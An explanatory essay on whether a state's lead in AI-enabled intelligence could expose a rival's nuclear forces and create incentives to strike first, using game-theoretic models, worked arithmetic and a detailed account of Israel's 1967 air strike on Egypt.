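# One-sided transparency and the incentive to strike first between AI-leading and lagging states

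## The argument and the terms it uses

One-sided transparency means that one state can observe a rival's forces and plans far better than the rival can observe that state's. It matters most between nuclear-armed states, because a nuclear force deters attack only if enough of it would survive one, and concealment is one of the main ways to make it survive. Some analysts think a large lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could expose one side's forces while the other's stay hidden. In a crisis, the state ahead in AI-enabled intelligence (the leader) would then be tempted to destroy its rival's weapons by surprise, and the state behind it (the lagging state) would have a motive to fire those weapons before losing them. The underlying reasoning dates from the early Cold War, when the economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational sides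 could fall into war because each feared that the other was afraid enough to strike first.

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states quarrel over an island. The lagging state keeps sixty missiles on trucks, and as the dispute worsens it moves the trucks out of their garrisons into tunnels and onto forest tracks. The leading state's AI systems analyze satellite images, intercepted signals and road traffic, and on the third day its generals tell their president that they have a current position for fifty-seven of the sixty. The lagging state's commanders don't know that number. They know only that a foreign drone has twice appeared over a truck they thought was well hidden, and that they have no comparable view of the leading state's forces. The president must decide whether three unlocated missiles are few enough to risk a first strike, while the commanders have to judge whether one will come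 overnight.

### Terms

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe the main ways states secure it. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use road-mobile launchers, like the trucks in the example. No fixed amount of damage counts as unacceptable. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the devastation would be too great to call the outcome a win. Others favour "damage limitation", as American policy long has, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing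 twenty. A president who holds this second view might tolerate three missing missiles.

A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy the forces the victim could use to retaliate. Nuclear strategists also call it a counterforce first strike, or a "splendid" first strike if it destroys the whole arsenal. Missile defence can help the attacker by intercepting some of the missiles that survive. A decapitation strike aims to kill leaders or cut their communications so that no order to retaliate goes out. Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may hold the prime minister's instruction to retaliate if the country no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to bring about retaliation if an attack destroyed the national command, and Russia reportedly keeps it, according to an essay from the Modern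 War Institute at West Point. In a 2022 statement quoted in the same essay, North Korea said a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

Two less drastic precautions are launch on warning and predelegation. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. Predelegation gives subordinate commanders authority in advance to fire if their leaders are dead or out of reach. Both make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

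Preemption means striking because one believes an enemy is about to attack. Preventive war means striking when no attack is imminent, because one expects the balance of power to worsen. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study by Karl Mueller and colleagues, explains that the law has traditionally required a state claiming anticipatory self-defence to know with certainty or near certainty that its enemy is about to attack, which excludes preventive attacks.

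Writers on AI often blur the line between preemptive and preventive war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring dangerous AI. By the definitions above, that is preventive war, and Mueller classifies it that way in the same collection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also addresses this preventive motive, arguing that rivals who expected a state with a large AI lead to threaten their survival might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop it. The commanders in the example, by contrast, would be preempting, because they fear an attack tonight.

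Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2013) distinguishes it from arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. American and Soviet experts generally understood it as "first strike stability", according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Crisis stability can hold even when striking first is better than being struck, because striking first can still be much worse than no war at all. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) studied games that stay completely stable although each side would do better to strike first than second. An advantage in striking first becomes dangerous when a government also thinks war is so likely that a first strike looks like the least bad option.

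### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument can run as a chain, in which every link has to hold.

1. The leader can locate the lagging state's forces. The American effort to track Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War bears on this, and so does the present dispute over whether AI can find mobile launchers and submarines in spite of decoys.
2. The leader can destroy what it locates, before the lagging state can use it. Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967 is a case of success against aircraft. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are a harder trial, since Iran kept firing missiles from hiding.
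3. The lagging state believes that the leader can do both. Here the evidence concerns what the watched side knew: Soviet leaders in the Cold War, Hezbollah in 2024, and governments that find an intruder in their networks.
4. The lagging state would rather fire early than lose its weapons. China and North Korea, whose smaller arsenals rely on concealment, are the states to watch.
5. The leader foresees this early firing and so has a further reason to go first. The decisions of Israeli leaders in 1967, and of Israeli and American leaders over Iran, offer a check on whether governments reason in this way.

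Finding a weapon and destroying it are separate problems, and which is harder depends on the target. Govind Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the locations of missile silos are well known, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to be sure of destroying one. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy but very hard to find. He writes that an attacker must, at the same time, suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any remaining missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, they would survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing their position would not help an attacker destroy them. Formal models tend to combine all of this into one number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic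 Risk* (2025), for example, uses a single probability of neutralising an arsenal before it can retaliate.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the lagging state's motive to fire weapons because it expects to lose them if it holds them back. This pressure is weaker than the name suggests. A state that fires first guarantees a war it had only feared, against an enemy that still has most of its weapons, so firing first makes sense only for a government that already expects to be attacked. *Striking First* argues that the decision depends on the size of the advantage in going first and the certainty that the enemy would otherwise attack. The paper treats Israel in 1967 as a rare case in which both were high. In the Cuban missile crisis, a first strike looked far worse for the United States than the status quo, so even slight doubt that war was inevitable counted heavily against striking. Instead of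 striking first, the lagging state can scatter its vulnerable launchers, build more of them, or adopt launch on warning.

But those precautions are also one reason a government might come to expect an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as nuclear powers move closer to hair-trigger alert, they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. In the example, a third drone over a third truck would cause little alarm in peacetime, but much more on the night when the crews already had orders to fire on warning.

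Schelling examines the last link, in which the leader reacts to the lagging state's fear. He pictures a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns and neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) models the problem as a formal game in which each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or from irrationality. When that chance was one in five for each side, both held their fire; when it was four in five, both attacked. Mutual fear either left the peace intact or led both sides to attack. It did not make attack gradually more probable, even though such fear seems bound to feed on itself until, in Schelling's words, "so he will; so we must".

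One of his variants fits unequal rivals rather well. A calm player faces an opponent who is fairly likely to attack by mistake, and the calm player decides to attack first, partly because it can achieve surprise. Without a means of surprise, the calm player would hold back, its opponent would know this, and neither would attack. One-sided transparency gives the leader a means of surprise.

### Exposure and belief

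Exposure is how much a rival actually knows about a state's forces, leaders and plans, whether or not the state realises it. A lagging state may be in any of four positions, because it may or may not be exposed and may or may not believe that it is.

| | It believes that the leader can find its forces | It believes that its forces are safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader can find them** | Exposed and aware: real danger, and pressure to fire early | Exposed and unaware: real danger, no pressure |
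| **The leader cannot find them** | Hidden but convinced it is exposed: no real danger, but the same pressure | Hidden and confident: no real danger, no pressure |

The lagging state is under pressure to strike first only if it believes it is exposed, because commanders cannot react to a danger they don't know about. It will stay calm in a crisis if it doesn't know its launchers are being watched, but if it wrongly believes it is exposed, it may fire at a leading state that could not have disarmed it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accordingly gives more weight to what decision-makers believe about AI than to what it can do. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, from a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, likewise treats progress in AI and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the nuclear risks that states take.

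AI may make it more common for a state to be unaware that it is vulnerable. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a leader who merely got better at processing images and signals it already collected would give no outward sign of it, whereas rivals would notice an ocean filling up with sensors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the parallel case of a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems. A state that doesn't know it is vulnerable is under no use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but it also has no reason to move its launchers, which gives the leader its best opportunity to strike.

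That opportunity is hard to use for anything short of war. To win concessions, the leading state has to let the lagging state know, or at least suspect, what the leading state can see. The lagging state then becomes aware, and the pressure on it begins. It may also start hiding in new ways, which would weaken the advantage that made the threat possible. In the example, the president who telephones to say "we know where your missiles are" may get the island, but the call may also lead the lagging state to launch sixty missiles, or to hide forty trucks from his generals by the next morning.

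The leader's temptation to strike also depends on a belief, that it has found enough of its rival's forces. That belief may be wrong. Decoys might persuade a leader that it had located forces that were still hidden, and its strike would then bring on the retaliation it meant to prevent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that AI capability is much harder to estimate than the number of ships or warheads, and that a government that thought its military AI was far ahead might feel invincible. It notes that Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in Soviet favour, neither of which existed. The Modern War Institute essay says leads in the contest between hiding and finding are likely to be brief and hard to judge at the time, which might encourage arms racing but might also discourage first strikes.

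### Who expects an AI lead to have this effect

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, allowing the leading state to afford the satellites, missiles and interceptors needed for such a strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this, because the leading state would need close to complete confidence in a plan that it could never rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine a president being told that an AI system knew the position of every Chinese weapon, and to consider whether he would believe it and stake his own cities on it.

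The two camps disagree mostly about whether a leading state could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces. They are closer on what fear of such a strike might do. Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times and rely on launch on warning before anyone has built the hardware for such a strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani foresee arms racing and more accidents even if deterrence survives, and they worry about "windows of vulnerability" if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a premeditated disarming strike is unlikely even if a leading state became more confident of success. He sees more danger in "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis", which a temptation to strike first can make worse.

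## When striking first pays for each side

Each side's incentive to strike first depends on what it stands to gain or lose by doing so, and simple arithmetic can largely show when the gains would outweigh the losses.

### The leader's choice

Although it is mainly about races to deploy advanced AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also gives a rule for a first strike between nuclear powers. Let V be the value of the prize, D the damage the leader suffers if its strike fails, I the cost of carrying the strike out, and π the probability that it destroys the rival's whole arsenal before any of it can retaliate. If waiting brings neither gain nor loss, the leader strikes only if

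V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

For a first strike to pay, the prize has to be larger when retaliation would do more damage, and larger still when the strike is likely to fail. If π, the probability that the strike succeeds, is close to zero, no realistic prize is enough. Many people in the 1950s assumed it was, and thought that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other like two scorpions in a bottle. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned that belief in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

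π is hard to raise because the strike has to succeed against every weapon. Suppose the lagging state has 100 launchers, that the leader's chance against each is independent of the others, and that D is 1,000 and I is 10 in arbitrary units.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Prize needed if waiting is safe | Likelihood of enemy attack at which a strike pays with no prize |
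|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 170,000 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | about 1,760 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | about 116 | 0.11 |

A leader with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would miss at least one launcher in 994 out of 1,000 attempts, so the prize would have to be worth 170 times the damage for a first strike to be worthwhile. At 99.9%, a prize worth less than an eighth of the damage would be enough. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones for mobile launchers and submarines are in dispute.

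The last column drops the assumption that waiting is safe. If the leader thinks the lagging state will attack anyway with probability q and do the full damage D, its expected loss from waiting is qD. Striking is then better than waiting, even without any prize, once q exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / D. At 95% per launcher this never happens, because the leader would expect to lose slightly more by striking than from a certain attack. At 99.9%, an 11% likelihood of attack is enough. A leader with very good sensors might therefore strike only because it fears an attack.

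Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, used game theory to study this kind of last resort. In his models of the Cold War, a state acquires counterforce weapons to make its adversary believe there is some chance, however small, that it would strike if everything else failed, not so that it can attack with confidence. If he is right, a leading state could gain bargaining power from a disarming capability long before it was good enough to use except as a last resort.

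Treating the launchers as independent is a strong assumption, because real errors would often share a cause, such as a new kind of decoy that fools every sensor in the same way. Suppose the leader has a 99.9% chance against each launcher if its overall picture is right, but a 10% chance that the picture is wrong. π then falls from 0.90 to 0.81, and the prize needed doubles to about 240. Better tracking of individual launchers could not raise π above 0.9. The leader would also struggle to estimate that 10%, because it could learn little from years of accurate peacetime tracking about a trick the lagging state is saving for war.

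Correlation can help the attacker too. If a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and the outcomes are perfectly correlated, it destroys the whole arsenal 99 times in 100, compared with 37 times if the outcomes are independent. In the remaining case it destroys nothing, and the leader faces 100 missiles rather than one or two.

The formula assigns those outcomes the same loss, D. A leader who believed in damage limitation would instead count the surviving missiles. If each one did 10 units of damage and the leader won the prize regardless, a strike with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would leave five missiles on average, which would do 50 units of damage in retaliation. Any prize above 60 would justify the strike. With the same sensors and missiles, the threshold is therefore 170,000 or 60, depending on how the president weighs the loss of a few cities.

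American policy does not settle how a president would weigh the risk of retaliation. In an essay from Air University, Dallas Boyd points out that American leaders call even one act of nuclear terrorism intolerable, yet keep forces configured for a first strike that could bring far worse retaliation. He adds that the usual test of a successful first strike considers only assembled weapons, while counterterrorism policy also treats possession of fissile material as a danger.

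### The lagging state's choice

Let L be the cost to the lagging state of waiting and then losing its weapons to a disarming strike, and R the cost of the retaliation it would suffer if it fired first. If the attack comes with probability q, waiting costs qL on average, while firing brings R for certain. The lagging state therefore fires first only if

q > R / L

With R at 600 and L at 1,000, the state does better by striking first only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. Schelling gives the general rule in a note to *The Strategy of Conflict*: a player should compare what it would lose by attacking by mistake with what it would lose by holding back by mistake. Here, a needless attack loses 600, and waiting when the enemy does attack loses 400 more than striking first would have. The odds of an enemy attack therefore have to be better than three to two, which is the same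 60% threshold.

If R is at least as large as L, the lagging state never fires first, even if it is certain that an attack is coming. R is probably larger. A disarming strike aims at launchers, bases and bunkers, some of them far from any city, but a state that has just fired nuclear weapons at the leader's cities can expect retaliation against its own. The "use it or lose it" argument includes the loss of the weapons but omits the retaliation for using them. To make early firing rational, it needs a further premise that lowers R or raises L.

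The lagging state might strike first for damage limitation, firing at the leader's weapons rather than its cities in the hope of weakening the retaliation. War on the Rocks suggests that Russia might launch large preemptive attacks on American nuclear forces if it feared for its own, and that China lacks the means to do this now but may acquire them. But one-sided transparency makes this a poor option, because the lagging state would be firing mostly at silos with known positions while the leader's submarines stayed out of reach.

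Limited use is more plausible. War on the Rocks describes a conventional war in which Chinese or Russian leaders, afraid for their nuclear forces, fire a few weapons to terrify the United States into stopping. Suppose the lagging state expects a 30% chance of full retaliation, with a loss of 1,000, and otherwise a ceasefire. R is then only 300. If L is 600, firing is the better choice once an attack is more than 50% likely. The gamble depends on the leading state backing down. It doesn't protect the lagging state's remaining weapons, most of which are still in hiding, but it might end the war before the leading state finds them.

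The lagging state's rulers may also value revenge, in which case L should include the loss of their ability to hurt an attacker. With R at 1,000 and L at 600, they would never fire first. If they also valued revenge at 900, L would rise to 1,500, and they would fire first once they thought an attack more than 67% likely. Nuclear deterrence relies on a similar motive. Zagare (2023) recalls that Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of deterrence theory, thought the enemy must expect a state to be "vindictive and irrational" if attacked. Zagare objects that the classical theory needs governments to be rational while they are being deterred and irrational while they are deterring. In the lagging state, rulers who don't care about revenge have little reason to fire first, but they also have little reason to retaliate once most of their weapons are gone. A desire for revenge makes their threat to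 retaliate more believable, but it also gives them a motive to fire early.

### Alternatives to firing first

A lagging state that fears losing its weapons has at least five alternatives to striking first: dispersing them, building more, launching on warning, delegating launch authority in advance, and making concessions. Most of these add some risk of a launch that its government never intended.

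Dispersing its launchers is the lagging state's most efficient way to make a first strike less attractive. If moving the trucks into the forest cuts the leader's chance of destroying each launcher from 99% to 95%, the prize the leader needs for a strike to pay rises from 1,760 to about 170,000. Doubling the arsenal to 200 launchers, with the chance still at 99%, raises it only to about 6,500. However, crews on forest tracks are harder to guard and to reach by radio than crews in a garrison. The leader may also take a column of trucks leaving its base with live warheads as a sign that an attack is coming.

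Building more weapons takes years, so it can't help in a crisis that has already begun, and each added warhead or crew creates another chance of an accident. According to War on the Rocks, Russia and China would probably respond to an American build-up with their own, which under counterforce logic would require another American increase. Schelling nevertheless thought that larger arsenals could sometimes be safer. When he considered a treaty to limit missiles, he started from the number that would have to survive a first strike, and he warned that this could reverse the usual conclusion about disarmament.

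Launch on warning makes a first strike less attractive to the leader, even if the leader knows where every launcher is. Suppose the leader could destroy all 100 launchers with probability 0.90, but the lagging state has an even chance of launching its missiles in time. π then drops to 0.45, and the prize needed to justify a strike rises from 116 to about 1,230. But a false alarm could lead the lagging state to strike first, believing that it was striking back. Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and that for a given amount of money, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely.

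Predelegation lets officers retaliate if a strike kills or cuts off their leaders, but Schelling noted that a delegate might not make the decision that a president or cabinet would have reached after consultation. In a crisis, decisions can also depend on who is in the room and which studies they have finished. A local commander who has lost contact with the capital has even less information than the people in that room.

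Forces and communications that can survive an attack avoid much of this danger, because a government that trusts them can risk disbelieving an alarm. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a force able to survive protects against accidents, false alarms and preemptive attacks. Hermann, writing about relations between the superpowers in the 1980s, reports general agreement that stability would improve if both sides trusted their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive. A lagging state would find it hard to keep that confidence if it thought the leader could see everything.

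Conceding adds the least risk of accident. If giving up the disputed island is a smaller loss than qL, the lagging state loses less by conceding than by waiting, and conceding may remove the reason for the attack. But its launchers remain as exposed as before. If the leader won the island by revealing what it could see, the lagging state has to expect the leader to do the same in the next dispute.

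### Fear on both sides

Few strategists worked with formal models of this kind. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls the belief that game theory shaped nuclear strategy a myth. He quotes Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf and that the pages discussing game theory concepts could be counted on one hand. So the models can show which fears are logically consistent, but they are weak evidence about how governments decide.

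In Schelling's first model, mutual fear either changes nothing or makes both sides attack, depending on how likely each side is to attack by mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and both sides get 0 if they attack at the same time. Each side holds back as long as the other's chance of attacking by mistake is below 1 − h, so the threshold is 50% if h is 0.5.

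He modeled a gradual spiral of fear by giving each side an imperfect warning system. A government that grows more worried about an attack can then demand less evidence before it fires, which is a middle course between peace and war. This makes a false alarm more likely. The other government sees the greater danger and lowers its own standard, which alarms the first government again. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments either settle down or keep growing.

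In a simplified version of the model, suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of firing by mistake and adds half of whatever chance it sees on the other side. Both end up at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths, both end up at 10%. If each adds the full amount, both chances keep rising until war breaks out.

The spiral needs two nervous governments, and one-sided transparency may calm the leader, which has less need to guess when it can see clearly. If the leader adds only a tenth of the lagging state's chance of attacking to its own, while the lagging state still adds nine-tenths of the leader's, the chances settle at about 1.2% for the leader and 2.1% for the lagging state. This is an argument against the claim that a lead in sensing must be destabilising. It is strongest early in a crisis, because once the lagging state puts its missiles on alert, the leader sees that clearly too. O'Neill describes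 a later model by the economist Barry Nalebuff in which each side's estimate of the chance of an attack depends on what it thinks the other's estimate is, and an outside event raises both estimates until they reach a balance.

In Schelling's variant, the calm player's means of surprise led both sides to attack, so that player would have done better with less ability to surprise its rival. If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as peace, and the rival has a one in five chance of attacking by mistake, the calm player does better when its chance of achieving surprise is below 53%. Schelling advises such a player to weaken its own capacity for surprise where the rival can see it, or even to pay for a better warning system for the rival. He compares this to a business partner buying the other a padlock for their shared vault.

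Baliga and Sjöström show in *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) that expecting aggression makes a player more aggressive if conflict would do it little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the player more inclined to back down. A lagging state facing nuclear war would normally be more inclined to back down, but a leading state convinced that it could disarm its rival might think that both conditions for greater aggression were met.

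Powell concluded from his own games that writers on crisis stability pay too much attention to first-strike advantages, because stability depends on how several conditions combine, including the number of nuclear powers. In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell (2009) asks how likely war must seem before a first strike is justified. He shows that a crisis among M powers is completely stable if that threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four. The lagging state's ratio of R to L acts as such a threshold. At 0.6, as in the earlier example, it would be too low to guarantee stability among three powers, though war wouldn't necessarily follow.

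### Unequal arms and unequal sight

An advantage in weapons can make peace easier to keep, though not when both sides know exactly what peace is worth. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) study two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. When both have that knowledge, peace can last as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Unequal weapons make this harder because the stronger group has more to gain from attacking.

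The model then gives each group its own slightly inaccurate reading of what peace is worth. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so fear matters as well as greed. Peace lasts only if the product of what each group would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent is larger than the product of what each would gain by attacking an opponent that was about to attack. This remains true even when the readings are almost perfect.

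With invented payoffs, and peace worth 10 to everyone, the comparison looks like this.

| Case | Attacks by surprise | Both attack | Suffers surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal groups | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| Stronger group | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Weaker group | 1 | −4 | −5 |
| Stronger group that can disarm the weaker | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Weaker group that the stronger can disarm | 1 | −4 | −25 |

Between equals, each side would lose 4 by breaking the peace and gain 5 by striking before the other attacks. Peace fails because the product of the two losses, 16, is less than the product of the two gains, 25. Between the stronger and weaker groups, the corresponding products are 18 and 1, so peace holds. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker would lose badly whether or not it struck first. The journal version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010),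 also reports that unequal strength can help peace.

The argument holds only if the weaker group keeps enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack unattractive to the stronger. Missile defence could weaken that deterrent. In a related paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel examine what happens when only one country acquires defensive weapons, which limit the other's ability to retaliate.

One-sided transparency differs from an advantage in weapons. More weapons on the stronger side can make the timing of an attack unimportant, but a view of the rival's launchers makes timing very important, because the view is most useful before the missiles leave. The last two rows of the table show this change. The stronger group still prefers peace to a surprise attack, by 10 to 9, but peace fails because the products are now 9 and 21. The weaker group's fear of losing its weapons before it can use them is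 enough to make peace fail.

A similar point applies to the paper's finding that very destructive weapons tend to deter, while weapons of middling power can make war more likely. Nuclear weapons deter in the model because, when both sides have enough of them, the victim of a surprise attack is hardly worse off than if both had attacked together. That would no longer be true if one side could reliably disarm the other by striking first.

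But the model assumes that a group would always rather attack at the same moment as its enemy than wait to be surprised. For the lagging state, this means assuming that L is greater than R. If retaliation against its cities would be worse than the loss of its launchers, the −25 in the table is far too low, and the lagging state no longer has a motive to fire first.

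## Israel's air strike on Egypt, June 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, the Israeli air force attacked Egypt's air bases and, in two waves, destroyed nearly three-quarters of Egypt's warplanes, most of them on the ground. The operation, called Focus (Moked in Hebrew), opened the Six-Day War. It was a disarming strike with conventional weapons against the air force that Egypt could have used to bomb Israel's cities and airfields. Israel had watched Egypt's air force for years and knew far more about it than Egypt knew about Israel's.

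The crisis began in mid-May, when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israeli troops were massing to invade Syria. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai Peninsula and demanded that a United Nations force there withdraw. On 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel regarded as a cause for war.

### What Israel knew

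The plan was much older than the crisis. Aeronautics Magazine's *Operation Focus* traces it to the aftermath of the 1956 Suez war and credits it mainly to Ezer Weizman, who commanded the air force until 1966. Pilots practised against mock Egyptian airfields in the Negev desert while intelligence officers collected details of the real ones, according to The National Interest's *Explained*. The military historian Eric Hammel writes that planners updated their plans almost every week.

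Israel learned some of this by flying over Egypt. By December 1966, Israeli aircraft were entering Egyptian airspace daily, as far as the Suez Canal, and had flown over Cairo several times, according to Kurtulus (2007) in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*. Israeli analysts also studied the Soviet doctrine that Arab armies followed. This helped them work out how enemy commanders would think, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Israel’s Air Force seized the advantage in the Six-Day War*.

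Israel used its knowledge of Egyptian routines to choose when to attack, according to Military Historian's *The Israeli Air Force & Operation Moked*. Egypt was prepared for an attack at dawn, the obvious hour. Hammel describes pilots waiting in their cockpits before sunrise and pairs of MiG fighters patrolling the Sinai frontier from 4:00 to 7:35, Israeli time. Then the patrols landed and nearly every pilot went to breakfast. Most senior commanders were travelling to work and would be out of reach until 8:00. Israel attacked at 7:45, which was 8:45 in Egypt.

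At 7:45, Egypt's top soldier, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, and its air force chief, General Sidki Mahmoud, were flying in a transport plane fitted out as a command post. Egypt had reportedly shut down much of its air defence that morning for fear that rebel troops would shoot the plane down. It is unclear whether Israel knew of the flight in advance, so the timing may have been luck.

Israel's attack route depended on what it knew about radar and missiles. The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* (1967) reports that the attackers came through gaps in radar coverage and that some flew out over the Mediterranean first to arrive from the northwest. They flew at roughly 150 to 500 feet, and Egypt's Soviet-supplied SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles worked only above 4,000 feet.

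Israel also exploited a routine that Egyptian radar operators were used to seeing. In Hammel's account, forty Israeli jets had flown out over the sea at the same time every morning for two years, then dived below the radar horizon and gone home. On 5 June the operators saw the usual flight and did not find it suspicious. The National Interest's *How Israel's Air Force Really Won the Six-Day War* instead describes sixteen training jets imitating the normal patrol on its usual radio frequencies. In both accounts, Egypt could see enough of Israel's air force to learn its routine, but could not see that almost all the rest of the force was taking off.

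Information about individual bases affected the choice of weapons. Hammel describes French-made bombs with small rockets that slowed them and then drove them straight down into a concrete runway. Some had fuses that delayed the explosion for hours to keep repair crews away. Aeronautics Magazine says Israel developed the runway bomb itself, while the CIA could not confirm in June 1967 that a new bomb existed. At El Arish, in Sinai, the pilots spared the runway because the army expected to capture the base within a day and wanted to use it to fly out its wounded.

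It is unclear whether Israeli pilots could tell real aircraft from decoys. Hammel says they left nearly all the dummy aircraft alone, thanks to superb intelligence. The CIA also noticed that the dummies seemed undamaged, but suggested this was because cannon shells that set a fuelled aircraft on fire would have little effect on a dummy. The pilots may therefore have shot at some dummies without leaving much trace.

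### The attack

Israel committed 183 combat aircraft, which Military Historian puts at 95% of its air force. According to the University of Michigan's *Operation Focus*, only twelve jets stayed behind. Miryam Institute's *The Six Day War* points out that this was far fewer than any known military doctrine would advise. Egypt had thirty Tu-16 bombers that could each carry ten tons of bombs. If the strike had missed them, one raid could have dropped 300 tons on Israeli cities, with about a dozen fighters to stop it.

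At 7:45, groups of four aircraft hit nine Egyptian airfields simultaneously, and another group hit a tenth a few minutes later. They bombed the runways first, to trap the planes, then returned to strafe. A new group arrived every ten minutes and stayed for seven, leaving three minutes for navigational errors. During the first 80 minutes, Hammel writes, only eight pairs of Egyptian interceptors tried to take off, and none reached the end of its runway. Sixteen Israeli Mirages, arriving in two groups three minutes apart, destroyed all thirty Tu-16s.

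Twenty Egyptian fighters escaped the first attacks because Egypt had recently moved them to Hurghada, on the Red Sea, after Israeli jets feinted in that direction. They flew north to help and lost four planes in a fight with Israeli Mirages. The rest ran short of fuel over cratered runways, and most crashed or were badly damaged as they tried to land.

| Wave and starting time in Israel | Sorties | Targets | Aircraft destroyed |
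|---|---|---|---|
| First, 7:45 | 101 to 183, depending on the count | 10 or 11 Egyptian airfields | 197 Egyptian |
| Second, 9:30 | 164 | 14 Egyptian airfields | 107 Egyptian, 2 Syrian |
| Third, 12:15 | 201 | Egypt, Syria, Jordan and one base in Iraq | Mainly Syrian and Jordanian |

The third wave was partly improvised. According to the Israeli military's *Operation Moked (1967)*, the air force commander redirected planes to Syria at 11:30, after a Syrian air attack. Jordan also entered the war, because King Hussein believed false reports of Egyptian success. The CIA thought Israel had counted on poor communications between the Arab states to give it time to finish with Egypt first.

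Estimates of aircraft losses vary. Kurtulus gives Egypt's losses as 304 of 419 warplanes, the total for the first two waves. A higher count of 338 probably includes transports and helicopters. The University of Michigan account gives lower first-day losses of 80% of Egypt's bombers and 55% of its fighters. Syria lost about half its air force, or some 60 aircraft. Jordan lost all its combat aircraft, between 21 and 34 depending on the count, and Iraq lost about 23. The CIA cited an Israeli claim of 440 Arab aircraft destroyed, while Israel Defense's *50 Years since the Six-Day War and the Remarkable Operation Moked* gives about 450 for the whole war. Israel lost 19 planes in the operation, mostly to ground fire, and about 46 in the war.

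### What Egypt believed

Egypt knew that Israel might attack. In a speech that July, Nasser said he had told his senior officers on 2 June to expect an Israeli strike within two or three days, aimed first at Egypt's air force. He was explaining a defeat to his public, so he had a motive to claim he had foreseen the attack. But the dawn patrols show that the air force took the danger seriously, at least in the early morning.

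Egypt's commanders seem not to have understood how exposed they were. They had prepared for a strike at dawn, but not for an attacker that knew when their patrols landed and where their radar had gaps. In the earlier table's terms, Egypt was exposed and mostly unaware of it.

The CIA found that Egypt had made very little effort to disperse or camouflage its aircraft, and that three or more sometimes stood wingtip to wingtip in the open. Israel had learned from the 1956 war and begun building underground concrete shelters for its fighters. Egypt apparently did nothing comparable, even though British and French aircraft had destroyed its planes on the ground in that war. Kurtulus mentions Egypt's long war in Yemen, cuts to its defence budget, and senior officers who owed their posts to family and political ties. During the crisis Egypt also moved aircraft into Sinai, closer to Israel. Some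 were parked in revetments, which have protective walls but no roof, and Israeli pilots destroyed those too.

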